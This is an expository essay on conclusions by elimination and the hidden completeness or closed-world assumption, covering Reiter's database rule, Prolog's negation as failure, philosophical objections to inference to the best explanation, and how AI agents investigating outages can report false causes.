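# Conclusions by elimination and the hidden closed-world assumption in AI reasoning

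## What a conclusion by elimination is and what it takes for granted

To draw a conclusion by elimination, a reasoner lists the possible explanations of a fact, rules out all but one, and accepts the one that is left. Doctors reason this way about symptoms, detectives about suspects, and engineers about broken machines. AI systems that investigate faults now do it too.

Suppose a web shop goes down and its operator asks an AI agent (a language model that can query logs and run commands) to find out why. The agent lists four possible causes: a faulty software release, a surge in traffic, a network fault between the application server and the database, and a fault in the database itself. It searches the release log and finds no release that day. Traffic is high, but the shop handled heavier traffic last month without trouble. The agent pings the database server (sends it a small test message)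 and gets an answer, so it rules out a network fault. It then reports that the database caused the outage, although it has found nothing wrong with the database.

The four explanations are the candidates, and the database fault is the survivor, the one left after the agent has ruled out the others. A list is exhaustive if it is certain to contain the true explanation. The agent's conclusion depends on the completeness assumption, the unstated premise that its list is exhaustive.

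### The argument written out

Let A stand for the release, B for the traffic, C for the network and D for the database. The agent's reasoning is then:

1. A or B or C or D.
2. Not A.
3. Not B.
4. Not C.
5. Therefore D.

This is a deduction, an argument whose conclusion must be true if all its premises are. If the premises were true and D were false, then A, B, C and D would all be false, which contradicts line 1. The argument is valid for any subject matter, so its validity doesn't show that the premises are true. If one of them is false, the conclusion may be false too, however carefully the agent reasoned.

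In *Eliminative Abduction*, the philosopher Alexander Bird sets out the same form for scientific explanation and names it after Sherlock Holmes, because it follows Holmes's maxim about eliminating the impossible. Bird splits line 1 into two claims: that the fact has an explanation, and that only the listed hypotheses could explain it. Line 1 can therefore fail even when nobody has overlooked a cause. If 16% of a lecture audience is left-handed, compared with about 12% of the population, the difference may be due to chance and have no further explanation. The same may be true of a brief fluctuation in a server's error rate. But chance fluctuation doesn't account for a shop going down completely, so in the outage example line 1 depends mainly on the second claim, that there are no other hypotheses.

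The agent built the list by abduction rather than deduction, reasoning from observations to a hypothesis that would explain them. A bad release would explain a dead website, so the agent added a bad release to the list. Abduction produces candidates one at a time, and no step in it guarantees that the list is complete.

Line 1 becomes certain if we add a catch-all hypothesis E, that the truth is something not on the list. E holds exactly when A, B, C and D are all false, so "A or B or C or D or E" is true as a matter of logic. But ruling out A, B and C then leaves "D or E". To conclude D, the agent must also reject E, which is the same as making the completeness assumption. The agent can't reject E by searching a log, as it might with a release, because no log records "something else".

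### How it goes wrong

If an expired security certificate took the shop down, the report is wrong even if all three rejections are correct. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter in the company's handbook for its reliability engineers, describes a real case of this kind. An application on App Engine, Google's hosting platform, had become nearly ten times slower. Such a jump usually means more traffic or a changed configuration, but the engineers could rule out both because traffic had spiked only briefly while the slowness lasted for days, and the slowness had begun on a Saturday with no release under way. A developer then noticed that one type of database call had risen along with the delays, which suggested a missing index. The engineers dropped that theory when they found that images that never touch the database were also loading slowly.

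The engineers had not considered the actual cause. An automated security scanner had probed the application and, through an old bug, created thousands of unnecessary entries in an access list, which the application then checked on every request. The engineers had noticed a small rise in database writes just before the slowdown but dismissed it as coincidence. They moved the application to more powerful machines and left the question open, and its developers later measured where the time was going. If the engineers had settled on the index theory because they had correctly ruled out two other explanations, they would have reported a false cause.

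Even when the list of candidates is complete, the agent can wrongly reject one of them. It found no release in the log, but perhaps it searched the wrong day. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that investigates incidents at Meta, and states that an empty result counts against a candidate only if the search's target, time range, permissions and result status were all valid. A timeout is therefore not evidence either way. The agent's ping could also mislead if it was sent from the agent's own machine, since the application server may reach the database by a different route. Google's chapter describes the opposite error, in which a firewall that admits only one address blocks an engineer's ping and makes a healthy network look faulty.

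Philosophers disagree about whether any hypothesis can be conclusively rejected. In the 1840s the physician Ignaz Semmelweis investigated why childbed fever killed far more women in one maternity ward of Vienna's General Hospital than in the other. One possible cause was fear of the priest who walked through the deadlier ward on his way to give the last rites. Semmelweis had the priest take another route, and deaths did not fall. Bird regards the hypothesis as refuted. Alex Broadbent, whose reply Bird reports, objected that the priest's effect might have been delayed, or that his sudden absence might have alarmed the patients just as much. Few people would defend the priest hypothesis this way, but delayed effects are common in computing. An online shop can stay slow for a while after engineers withdraw a bad release, because requests have piled up, and an investigator who checks too soon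 will wrongly rule out the release as the cause.

Joint causes raise a different problem. The "or" in line 1 allows for them, since more than one candidate can be true. But the agent dismissed traffic because heavier traffic did no harm last month, which shows only that traffic alone does not bring the shop down. Line 3 requires that traffic played no part. If the surge and a slow database brought the shop down together, and neither would have done so alone, the report is half right, and an investigator who tests each candidate separately could reject them all.

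Engineers who study outages consider it normal for several causes to act together. In Kitchen Soap's *Each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012), the engineer John Allspaw agreed with Richard Cook, a researcher on safety in complex systems, that failures in such systems always need several contributing causes. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, keep the term "root cause" but define it as the earliest condition in the investigated chain on which an operator could have acted, and they add that an incident may have several. In their example, a payment service's new release keeps too much data in memory. The service stalls, the checkout page retries its slow calls, and the retries add traffic that slows everything further. Asking whether the release or the traffic caused this incident would be a mistake, because both contributed.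 According to Ghosh and colleagues, when withdrawing a software change fails to restore a service, that is evidence against the change being the only active cause, but it may still be one of them.

### Where the list is certain to be complete

The rules of Sudoku guarantee that the list of candidates is complete, because every cell must hold one digit from 1 to 9. No digit may repeat in a row, column or box, so once eight different digits appear elsewhere in a cell's row, column and box, the ninth belongs in the cell, and the solver needs no further evidence for it. An earlier mistake can still lead the solver to reject the right digit.

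Mathematicians get the same assurance from Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Many proofs split into cases, and *Interactive Theorem Proving using Lean, Winter 2026/27*, a university course, explains why Lean can check whether the split is complete. In Lean, the definition of a type lists the ways to build a value of that type. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. If an author omits either case, Lean reports an error. Lean's reference manual also describes an underscore pattern that matches any value. This guarantees coverage, but the author must then supply a result that holds for everything the underscore covers.

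The author has to show that no case is missing, and Lean sometimes reports missing cases when there are none. Kusterer (2025), in *how to avoid wrong detection of missing cases in match?*, posted a function that handles every whole number from 0 to 15. Lean accepted it when the condition was "at most 15" but reported missing cases when the condition was "less than 16", which is equivalent for whole numbers. Lean is just as strict with proofs written by a language model. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean (2026)* has an error category for proofs that end with goals still open, which includes incomplete case splits.

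Even this guarantee depends on the definitions. The Lean course defines a type called Colour with three members, red, green and blue. Lean will accept a three-way split on that type as complete, although a real door could be yellow. An engineer could likewise define a type of outage causes with four members and obtain a machine-checked proof that D follows, even if the real outage had a fifth cause. Mathematicians face the same problem when they translate a problem into Lean, because Lean can accept a statement that doesn't mean what the original problem meant. For *MathAdv*, a benchmark with 298 formal problem statements, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) therefore had a second language model and human experts check each statement against the original.

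No definition fixes the possible causes of a disease or a crash, or the possible motives for an act. Bird's account of the search for the cause of AIDS shows what elimination can achieve without such a definition. In the early 1980s researchers considered recreational drugs, an immune system overloaded by common infections, an unknown bacterium and an unknown virus. Then haemophiliacs and recipients of blood transfusions fell ill, among them a baby, which ruled out the explanations based on drugs and sexual habits. The clotting product that haemophiliacs take passes through a filter that holds back bacteria, so a bacterium was ruled out too. That left a virus, but the filter would also have let through smaller agents. Research on prions, which are infectious proteins, was only beginning, so investigators would not have considered them. Bird concludes that elimination made a virus likely enough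 to be worth hunting for, but that isolating it in 1983 established it as the cause. Motives are even harder to identify by elimination, because there is no equivalent of the filter to rule some out and people often act on several at once.

Controlled experiments come closer to the Sudoku, because the experimenter constructs a complete list of possible causes and does not have to guess at it. If two wards are alike in every relevant respect except one, only that one can explain a remaining difference between them. Semmelweis noticed that the students who examined women in the deadlier ward came there from dissecting corpses, and he made them wash their hands in chlorinated water. From 1841 to 1846 mortality had averaged 9.92% in that ward and 3.88% in the other. From 1847 to 1858 the figures were 3.57% and 3.05%. The conclusion from such an experiment is only as specific as the intervention.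 Semmelweis had shown that something washing removed from the students' hands accounted for the gap, but his claim that it was "cadaveric matter" went beyond his evidence and was strictly false. The agent in the outage can seldom run such an experiment, because other things in a live shop keep changing while it tests one.

### Why machine-written reports conceal the assumption

The agent's report has a passage on the release log, another on the traffic graph and another on the ping, each with a query and a result that the operator can check. These passages record what the agent did to reject each candidate. The report doesn't mention the assumption that the list of candidates was complete, because no step the agent took corresponds to it. An operator who audits the report line by line may therefore find each line true and still come away with a false conclusion. In Lean, a proof with a missing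 case fails to check, but a reader of English prose may not notice the gap. Treating the list as complete resembles the closed-world assumption of database logic, under which any statement not recorded as true counts as false.

An AI system can back up its claims and still miss the right answer. Ghosh and colleagues at Meta, who warn that "a fluent answer can hide a lucky guess", score their system separately on whether valid evidence supports its claims and on whether it found the exact cause. It averaged 80% on the first measure but named the exact cause in 45% of scored cases. Either score would be a poor guide to the other. Incomplete lists of possible causes may not explain the gap, since some investigations end unresolved.

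A report's wording can also make a narrow list of causes look broad. In one incident from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a test of language models on cloud failures, a model blamed a "backend service, API, or database" for failed file uploads. The real cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, the component that distributes requests among servers. The answer still got high marks from automatic scoring based on shared words because it described the symptom correctly.

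In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at QCon London (2026), Alex Palcuie reports a similar case from Anthropic, where he helps keep the company's model Claude running. One recurring failure destroys a cache of saved computations, and the servers must redo the work, so requests and errors rise together. When asked about a graph of this rise, Claude attributed it to a shortage of capacity every time, even though Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. He warns that a new colleague would be convinced immediately. He presents the mistake as a confusion of correlation with causation, which it is, but the lost cache was also missing from the explanations Claude offered.

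Most tests of such systems cannot measure this weakness, because their design removes it. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) reports 48,000 simulated fault investigations by older open-weight models and catalogues sixteen kinds of reasoning failure, including fixing on one hypothesis too early. Each incident had a single fault, located in a component on a map of the system that the model could consult, so the list of possible locations was complete and joint causes could not arise. Even so, the best model's top three guesses contained the right location and type of fault in 36% of cases on the easier system and 9% on the harder one. These results show that the models often chose badly from a complete list of locations, but not what they would do with a fault that was not on the map.

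Palcuie's team now tells Claude to insert a to-do for a human wherever it is unsure of something in an incident report. Zhao and colleagues similarly ask for reports that separate observed facts from inferences and state the uncertainty of each inference. Both measures improve what a report states, but neither will expose the completeness assumption unless someone first makes the agent write it down.

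## The closed-world assumption in logic, databases and language models

The agent in the outage found no release in the log and concluded that there had been none. Databases make the same inference when they answer "no" because they hold no matching entry. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, stated this inference as an exact rule and worked out where it fails.

### Reiter's rule

The rule concerns atomic facts, which are statements such as "flight 12 operates on Monday" that contain no "not", "and" or "or". For every atomic fact that the database does not entail, the rule adds the negation of that fact. If DB is the database, the system answers questions from the larger set

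DB ∪ {not P : P is an atomic fact that DB does not entail}.

Suppose an airline's table lists flight 12 from Oslo to Bergen on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and a traveller asks whether it operates on Tuesday. Under the closed-world assumption, the system adds "flight 12 does not operate on Tuesday" because the table doesn't entail that it does, and answers no. Under the open-world assumption, the system may use only what the table entails. The table entails neither that the flight operates on Tuesday nor that it doesn't, so the answer is "unknown". To get a "no" there, a clerk would have to enter the days on which each flight does not operate and the cities it does not serve. Reiter argues for the closed-world assumption because negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones, so storing them all may be unfeasible.

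In exchange, the database has to be complete. Reiter writes, "There are no gaps in our knowledge." If the clerk has not entered the Tuesday flight yet, the system gives the traveller a false answer instead of the unhelpful one that the open-world reading would give. Reiter thought that most applications warrant the assumption, which seems right for an airline's own timetable. It is less clearly right for a release log, because an engineer may change a setting by hand on one server without leaving an entry.

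### Negation as failure

The programming language Prolog, in which a program consists of facts and if-then rules, reaches negative conclusions by trying to prove the positive statement and failing. Here is the flight table as a Prolog program:

```
operates(monday).
operates(wednesday).
operates(friday).
free(Day) :- \+ operates(Day).
```

The symbol `\+` means "not provable", so the last line makes a day free if Prolog cannot prove that the flight operates then. If a user asks whether Tuesday is free, Prolog proceeds as follows:

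1. It finds the rule for `free` and puts Tuesday in place of `Day`. It now has to establish `\+ operates(tuesday)`.
2. It starts a separate attempt to prove `operates(tuesday)`.
3. It compares this goal with the three facts. None matches, and no rule leads to `operates`, so the attempt fails.
4. It counts that failure as success for `\+ operates(tuesday)` and answers yes.

A proof that the flight does not operate on Tuesday would need a premise that bears on Tuesday, such as that the airline's only aircraft spends every Tuesday in the hangar. Prolog used no such premise. *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a section of an online AI textbook, points out that a program of purely positive facts and rules never entails a negation, so Prolog could not have derived this one from the three facts by ordinary logic.

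The SICS Prolog manual page *"is-not-provable" vs. "is-not-true"* warns programmers about this difference, using the example of a small database about a few people that contains nothing about death. Prolog will confirm that "Adam is dead" is not provable, but "Adam is not dead" does not follow. According to the manual, programmers can use one for the other only with complete information, which means that Prolog can prove every true instance and will fail on every false one, both in finite time. A program whose only rule is "p if p" does not meet this condition. Prolog tries to prove p by proving p and never stops, so it never fails and cannot conclude "not p". Reiter's rule would add "not p" at once, because the program does not entail p.

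*Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) showed that Prolog's negative conclusions all follow from a completed version of the database, in which each "if" becomes "if and only if". A programmer must assume this completed version for the conclusions to be sound. In the outage example, an engineer might write four rules: the shop goes down if there is a bad release, if there is too much traffic, if the network fails, or if the database fails. The completed version states that the shop goes down if *and only if* at least one of these happens. Since the shop is down, "A or B or C or D" follows, which is line 1 of the argument by elimination. The engineer wrote only that each of the four is enough to take the shop down, and the completion added the completeness assumption that nothing else could.

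New facts can overturn conclusions of this kind. If the airline adds a Tuesday flight to the table, Prolog can no longer derive that Tuesday is free. In ordinary deduction, by contrast, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when we add more. Logicians call ordinary deduction monotonic and negation as failure non-monotonic. In the textbook's example, an agent that has heard nothing about a beach concludes that a holiday resort is not on one. When it learns that the resort is on a beach, it withdraws that conclusion and infers that guests can swim. It withdraws the conclusion about swimming when it learns that the resort is in an enclosed bay near a big city, and restores it when it learns that the bay is in British Columbia.

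The outage report's conclusion can be revised in the same way. If the engineer adds a fifth rule, for an expired security certificate, they can conclude from the same three rejections only that the cause is the database or the certificate.

### From "A or B" to a contradiction

Reiter gives the example of a database that contains only the statement "A or B", which could stand for "the release or the database server caused the outage". The database entails neither A nor B, because either one could be false while the other is true. Reiter's rule therefore adds both "not A" and "not B", which together contradict "A or B".

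Reiter also proved that the rule never causes a contradiction in a consistent Horn database. In such a database, every statement can be written as a list of alternatives of which at most one is not negated. Plain facts and if-then rules with a single conclusion qualify, so the rule is safe to use on the flight table. Reiter's proof does not cover the premise from which elimination starts, "A or B or C or D", because it has four alternatives that are not negated. The rule contradicts this premise while the investigation is undecided, but no longer does so once real evidence has ruled out A, B and C, since the database then entails D.

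An investigator who makes this mistake may never see the contradiction, because investigators usually rule out candidates one at a time. Suppose an agent has no evidence for any of the four causes and treats "no evidence for it" as "false". It rules out the release, then the traffic, then the network, and stops there, concluding that the database is the cause. If it had worked through the list in the opposite order, it would have blamed the release. To rule out a candidate, the agent needs either evidence against it or a record complete enough that a missing entry is evidence against it.

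Circumscription, another formal method for reasoning from incomplete information, avoids the contradiction by comparing whole situations. "A or B" is true in three of them: A alone, B alone, and both together. Circumscription discards any situation that would still fit the statement if fewer atomic facts were true, so it discards "both". Its conclusions are whatever holds in all the remaining situations. Here it follows that exactly one of A and B is true, but not which one. This is consistent but can still be wrong. A coin thrown onto a chessboard can land across a black square and a white one, but circumscription rules this out. It would also rule out an outage in which a traffic surge and a slow database together brought the shop down.

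### Complete records and complete lists of candidates

Another of Reiter's examples has four teachers and a table of who teaches whom. The table shows two of them teaching a particular student. If someone asks who does not teach that student, the expected answer is the other two. This answer assumes that the table records every case of teaching and that the school has no teachers besides these four. Logicians call the second assumption domain closure. If the table is missing an entry, the answer may wrongly include someone who does teach the student, and if the school has a fifth teacher, it may leave someone out even though the table is complete and correct for the four it covers.

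Elimination needs both assumptions, at different steps. The agent relies on domain closure for line 1, and on the assumption that the records are complete when it rules out a release because the log shows none.

Reiter's rule only negates statements that the database has the vocabulary to express, so it does not add "there is no fifth cause" just because no fifth cause is recorded. If the database has no name for the security certificate, the rule cannot add "the certificate did not cause the outage", and the system cannot flag the omission.

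Sudoku and Lean close the domain by definition, while ordinary puzzles rely on convention to close it. In a well-known puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. A solver who proposes walking to the nearest bridge doesn't contradict anything in the puzzle. We reject the answer because we assume that a puzzle mentions everything relevant to its solution. Its author has usually made sure that it does, but nobody has made sure that the description of an outage is complete.

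A database can be partly closed. Its administrator can leave it open in general and add completeness statements, each of which declares one part complete. Suppose the airline declares that its table contains all its domestic flights in December, and a user asks whether it flies from Oslo to Bergen on a given Tuesday that month. If the table lists no such flight, the answer is "no". For a flight from Oslo to Paris that isn't listed, the answer is "unknown", because the declaration doesn't cover international flights. Whether any flight leaves Oslo that day depends on both parts, so the answer is "yes" if the table lists one and "unknown" otherwise.

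A completeness statement for the release log might be that it contains every release made through the company's deployment system since Monday. This would let the agent rule out a release of that kind, but not a change that someone made by hand. An engineer can check whether the statement is true by comparing the log with the software versions running on the servers. The corresponding statement about candidates would be that only these four things can take the shop down, and no similar inventory exists for checking it. An AI system could still give its user both statements and its grounds for them.

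### Language models and missing premises

A language model's prompt usually doesn't specify whether an unmentioned fact is false or unknown. *Open-World LLM Logical Reasoning* (Mo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, studies problems whose stated premises are too few to settle the conclusion. It uses "closed world" differently from Reiter, to mean that a problem states every premise the conclusion needs. To create open-world problems, Mo, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 identify the common-knowledge premises in two collections of logic problems, FOLIO and Multi-LogiEval, and then deleted those premises.

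OpenIKLR has a language model translate each problem into formal logic, and a theorem prover then tests whether the conclusion follows. If it does not, the model proposes the smallest set of premises that would complete the proof, and the prover tests again. Once the proof succeeds, the model judges whether the added premises are true. For example, given the premise that a nail is made of iron and the question whether it conducts electricity, the model first adds that iron conducts electricity. The prover still fails, because nothing connects the nail to the properties of its material. The model then adds that objects made of a conductive material conduct electricity, and the proof succeeds. The system allows up to four rounds, and if they fail, it often falls back on the model's ordinary step-by-step answer.

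In the hardest version of Multi-LogiEval, where 90% of the problems lacked premises, OpenIKLR raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 51% with step-by-step reasoning to 69%, and that of GPT-5 from 53% to 67%. The gains on FOLIO were smaller, from 80% to 84% for GPT-5. LINC, an earlier method that also uses a theorem prover but adds no premises, reached only 21% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Such a low score on true-or-false problems suggests that "unknown" was counted as an error, although it is often the correct answer given only the stated premises.

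In the first round, the fact check on the added premises rejected 80% of the cases that had passed the prover, and in the fourth round it still rejected 44%. This is the most useful result for elimination, because "these are the only four causes" is also a premise that is easy to add to make a conclusion follow. Mo and colleagues could use a language model as the fact checker because they had deleted common knowledge, which a model can recall, but a model can't recall whether last night's outage had a fifth cause.

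### Reasoning under a stated assumption

Some tests tell the model which assumption to make. *ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) tested eleven models on 600 problems about small artificial worlds of nine to twelve objects. Each problem has a default rule of the form "objects of this sort have that property, unless they are abnormal", and several worlds in which some objects break it. The model must write one formula that defines "abnormal", so that the default holds in every world with as few exceptions as possible. The program Z3 checks each answer exactly.

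The problems come in three versions. In the closed-world version, any fact the prompt doesn't list is false. In the other two, the prompt marks some facts as unknown. One accepts a formula if the default holds under *some* way of filling in the unknown facts, and the other only if it holds under *every* way. Elimination involves the same distinction. A candidate is still possible if it fits the evidence under some way of filling the gaps, but a conclusion has to hold under all of them.

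Batzoglou tested each formula on the worlds in the prompt and then on new worlds of the same kind. The table gives the share of problems in which the formula worked in every world, first for the prompt's worlds and then for the new ones.

| Model | Closed world | Some completion | Every completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% → 87% | 98% → 51% | 99% → 49% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96% → 88% | 95% → 85% | 96% → 69% |
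| GPT-5.4 | 76% → 18% | 86% → 25% | 94% → 33% |

Most of the stronger models can satisfy the strict requirement on the worlds in the prompt, but their formulas often fail on new ones. GPT-5.4 needed the fewest exceptions on the prompt's worlds, but its formulas were about six times as long as Grok's and seem to have been fitted to those particular worlds. The drop from the first column to the last doesn't cleanly measure how much harder open-world reasoning is, because the versions use different problems and the strictest one adds two default rules. Every prompt also states how to treat missing facts, so the test can't show whether a model would choose the right treatment by itself.

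### Reasoning about part of a program

Programmers often show a language model one function from a large program and ask whether it contains a bug. The answer may depend on code the model has not seen. In *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues propose a definition of correctness for such answers. They treat the fragment as standing for all the complete programs that could contain it, and use the term "completion model" for the set of programs one is willing to consider. The answer "this code has a bug" is then correct if at least one program in the set shows the bug, while "this code is safe" is correct only if every program in the set is safe.

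One of their examples comes from cURL, a widely used program for transferring data. A short function writes a character into a block of memory without checking that there is room. A bug report claimed that the function could write past the end of the block, which does happen if a program calls it twice with room for only one character. The cURL developers rejected the report because the function's callers are supposed to check for room first. Both sides reasoned correctly, but about different sets of programs. Choosing the set plays the same role as domain closure does in elimination, and the bug report didn't state which set it assumed.

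To expose such assumptions, Liu and colleagues built a tool in which GPT-5.4 writes the missing code and an input that triggers the alleged bug. The tool then compiles and runs the result, making up to three attempts. It produced a working demonstration for 43 of 50 real vulnerabilities. Treating "no demonstration found" as "no bug", as negation as failure does, would have meant dismissing the other seven, which were also real. Liu and colleagues state the general rule that failing to construct an example does not show that none exists.

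They also ran the tool on 27 false claims, 12 from rejected cURL reports and 15 from programming exercises. It produced no demonstration for 16. For the other 11, it produced one only by assuming something unrealistic, such as several threads running a function that cURL never runs concurrently. When the researchers added the missing assumption to the prompt, the tool no longer produced any of the 11 demonstrations. They knew what the developers had intended when they wrote those additions, so the result shows that stating an assumption can correct the answer, but not that the model would have supplied the assumption itself. Coding agents can reduce the problem by looking up more files before they answer. But once an agent stops searching, its answer depends on what it assumes about the code it has not read.

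## Whether the only remaining explanation deserves belief

An investigator who has ruled out every candidate but one still needs a reason to think that the list included the true explanation. Philosophers of science disagree about what would count as such a reason. Most of their dispute concerns inference to the best explanation, a broader form of reasoning in which the investigator judges one candidate better than its rivals without having to refute them.

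Someone who comes home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables will conclude that there has been a burglary. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, discusses this example and gives the inference the following form:

1. E is a fact.
2. Among the available, competing explanations H1 to Hn, Hi would explain E best.
3. Therefore Hi.

An explanation is usually called "best" for some balance of simplicity, the range of facts it explains and its fit with what we already know. Peter Lipton, whose book *Inference to the Best Explanation* became the standard account, called this quality loveliness. Bird treats elimination as the extreme case, in which the evidence contradicts every rival and we accept the one remaining explanation, however unlovely it is.

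Woodward (2025), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, accepts believing an explanation only when separate evidence rules out the alternatives. A forecasting rule might be very useful if it were accurate, but that is no reason to think it is accurate. Similarly, Woodward argues, if a hypothesis would explain a great deal if it were true, that is a reason to investigate it but not to believe it. A reasoner who follows this advice still has to know what the alternatives are.

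### The best of a bad lot

Bas van Fraassen raised the best-known objection to inference to the best explanation in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). *Bad Lots, Good Explanations* (Iranzo 2001) reprints a passage in which he warns that "our selection may well be the best of a bad lot". We can compare the hypotheses on a list by weighing evidence, but to conclude that the best of them is probably true, we must already believe that the truth is more likely than not to be on the list. The comparison can't justify that belief, because nobody can compare a hypothesis with rivals that no one has proposed.

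Dellsén illustrates the point with a person who hears scratching and the patter of little feet in the wall and finds that some cheese has disappeared. The person thinks of three explanations: an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of the three, so both premises of the inference are true. But a prank is still very improbable, because there is almost certainly a mouse. Elimination would do no better. If a doctor rules out the hallucination and the person rules out the living cheese by common sense, only the prank remains.

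Lipton tried to avoid the problem by comparing a hypothesis with its negation. "There was a burglary" and "there was no burglary" cover every possibility, but "there was no burglary" doesn't explain the broken lock or anything else. As Dellsén points out, any hypothesis that explains the facts at all, including the prank in the story of the cheese, would beat its negation.

Lipton then proposed an indirect comparison. If a more specific hypothesis, such as a burglary at three o'clock, ranks above "no burglary", then "burglary" must also rank above "no burglary", because the specific hypothesis entails the general one. Dellsén answers that this comparison is no easier than the original, since "no burglary" still explains nothing. The method can also count against a hypothesis, by finding a rival that ranks above it. But a detective who finds a better suspect this way then has to ask the same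 question about the new suspect.

### Theories that nobody had thought of

Van Fraassen showed only that a list might lack the truth. P. Kyle Stanford, in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), argued from the history of science that it often does. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, reconstructs the argument in three steps:

1. Past scientists typically failed to conceive of serious alternatives to their successful theories.
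2. So present scientists probably fail to conceive of alternatives to theirs.
3. Therefore we should not believe our best present theories insofar as they rest on elimination.

One of Stanford's cases is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity, pangenesis. Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and form the corresponding parts of the offspring, so that the parent's body produces the child's traits. Stanford argues that Darwin never considered the idea on which later theories of heredity rest, that parent and child resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material. Judging the known theories more carefully would therefore not have helped. In *Explanatory Consolidation*, Dellsén accepts that such failures happen in science and that no conceptual manoeuvre will make them disappear.

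An older argument from history holds that most successful theories of the past turned out to be false, so ours probably will too. Defenders of science often reply that today's theories are better tested. Magnus notes that this doesn't answer Stanford, because testing known theories better doesn't make scientists better at thinking of new ones. There is even a reason to expect scientists to overlook some, since scientific communities make progress by working within a shared framework and would get little done if they waited to survey every possibility first.

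But Magnus also limits what the history can show. In 1785 no observation could have distinguished classical mechanics from special relativity, because physicists had only observed objects that moved slowly enough for the difference to be negligible. Even so, the two theories were not equally well supported, because by the standards of 1785 relativity would have been as far-fetched as the idea that we live in a computer simulation is now. This is a good defence of the physicists' rationality, but the more accurate theory was still missing from their list.

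Stanford accepts some uses of elimination. If one of five people in a secluded manor must have committed a murder, and the evidence clears four of them, the fifth is the murderer. Stanford's doubts concern theories about remote subjects, such as what matter is made of or what happened in the distant past. Magnus thinks even this is too sweeping, because some of those theories don't depend on elimination. Astronomers have observed during eclipses that the sun bends starlight, and they can infer that other stars do too because the sun is a typical star. Magnus concludes that the argument has to be made case by case, by asking whether a claim rests on elimination and whether its supporters have good reason to think they considered every serious alternative.

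### Does good ranking require true background beliefs?

Van Fraassen grants that scientists can rank the theories they have. Lipton replied that anyone who grants this can't also doubt that the truth is usually among those theories. To rank theories, scientists use background theories about which data matter and how their instruments work. If the background theories were badly wrong, false theories would often rank above true ones, so reliable ranking requires background theories that are mostly true. But scientists arrived at the background theories the same way, by thinking up candidates and ranking them. Lipton concluded that scientists must be fairly good at thinking up true theories.

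Dellsén objects that "reliable ranking" has two meanings here. It may mean that scientists rank theories according to the evidence they have. Van Fraassen grants this much, but it doesn't require a true background, because evidence can mislead. It may instead mean that scientists rank theories by how close they are to the truth, which would require a largely true background, but scientists can't do that. When Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents drift, the available evidence favoured fixed continents, partly because it indicated that continents could not move as fast as his theory required. Geologists who ranked his theory lower were following their evidence. The evidence came to favour drift only in the 1950s or 1960s, with data from new oceanographic technology.

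Iranzo adds that scientists seldom compare more than three hypotheses at once. With two, guessing ranks the truer one first half the time, so one correct ranking is little evidence that the background theories are sound. Lipton could answer that he means a steady record of correct rankings, which guessing would not produce.

Stathis Psillos similarly argued that background knowledge narrows the possible explanations to a few good ones before scientists compare them. Iranzo replies that the background theories were themselves chosen from earlier lists, any of which may have left out the truth. Scientists also sometimes have to reject background knowledge to make progress, as Einstein did when he proposed that light comes in quanta although the established theory treated it as a wave.

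Background knowledge makes most lists of explanations useful, so it would be a mistake to dismiss it altogether. But even if Lipton is right about science as a whole, his argument supports a general tendency, not the completeness of a particular list. For example, an engineer can know a great deal about servers and still forget that security certificates expire.

### Is the form of the inference to blame?

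Jonah Schupbach replied in 2014 that van Fraassen's objection would count against every form of inference, since any inference can lead to a false conclusion from bad inputs. Logicians don't reject the rule "if P then Q; P; therefore Q" because someone might apply it to a false P, and Schupbach thought it equally unfair to blame inference to the best explanation for a poor list of candidate explanations. In his view, an inference should be judged by whether it leads from good inputs to good conclusions.

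Dellsén answers that the hypotheses on the list are not premises. The premise is only that one of them is the best available, which can be true even when all of them are false. In the cheese story, true premises lead to a very unlikely conclusion, which cannot happen with the rule "if P then Q; P; therefore Q".

Schupbach might respond that we should judge the inference on the assumption that at least one listed hypothesis is true. Dellsén shows that a plainly bad argument would then pass:

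1. A source has proposed hypotheses H1 to Hn.
2. The evidence has refuted all of them except Hn.
3. Therefore Hn.

If one of the hypotheses must be true, eliminating the others proves the last one. Without that assumption, accepting the last one means trusting the source of the hypotheses even though all its other proposals have failed.

This is elimination with the completeness assumption left out. An investigator may grow more confident in the remaining explanation each time another is ruled out, but a run of failures could just as well show that whoever made the list doesn't understand the problem. When the investigator states "A or B or C or D" as a premise, Schupbach's defence works, because a list that omits the true explanation makes that premise false but leaves the argument valid. But the investigator then has to justify the premise. *The Nature and Limits of Eliminative Reasoning*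 (2026), a talk abstract, describes this as the familiar worry that elimination only moves the problem to the construction of the space of alternatives.

### Dellsén's requirement that an explanation be good enough

Many philosophers respond to van Fraassen by requiring that the best explanation also be good enough. Dellsén argues that no minimum level of loveliness would work as the standard. We can tell that a sun-centred model of the planets is simpler than an earth-centred one, but we have no scale for measuring how simple either is by itself. It is also unclear where the threshold should lie. If only the best possible explanation could reach it, there would be no point in comparing candidates. If it were lower, an explanation could reach it while a better one remained unconceived.

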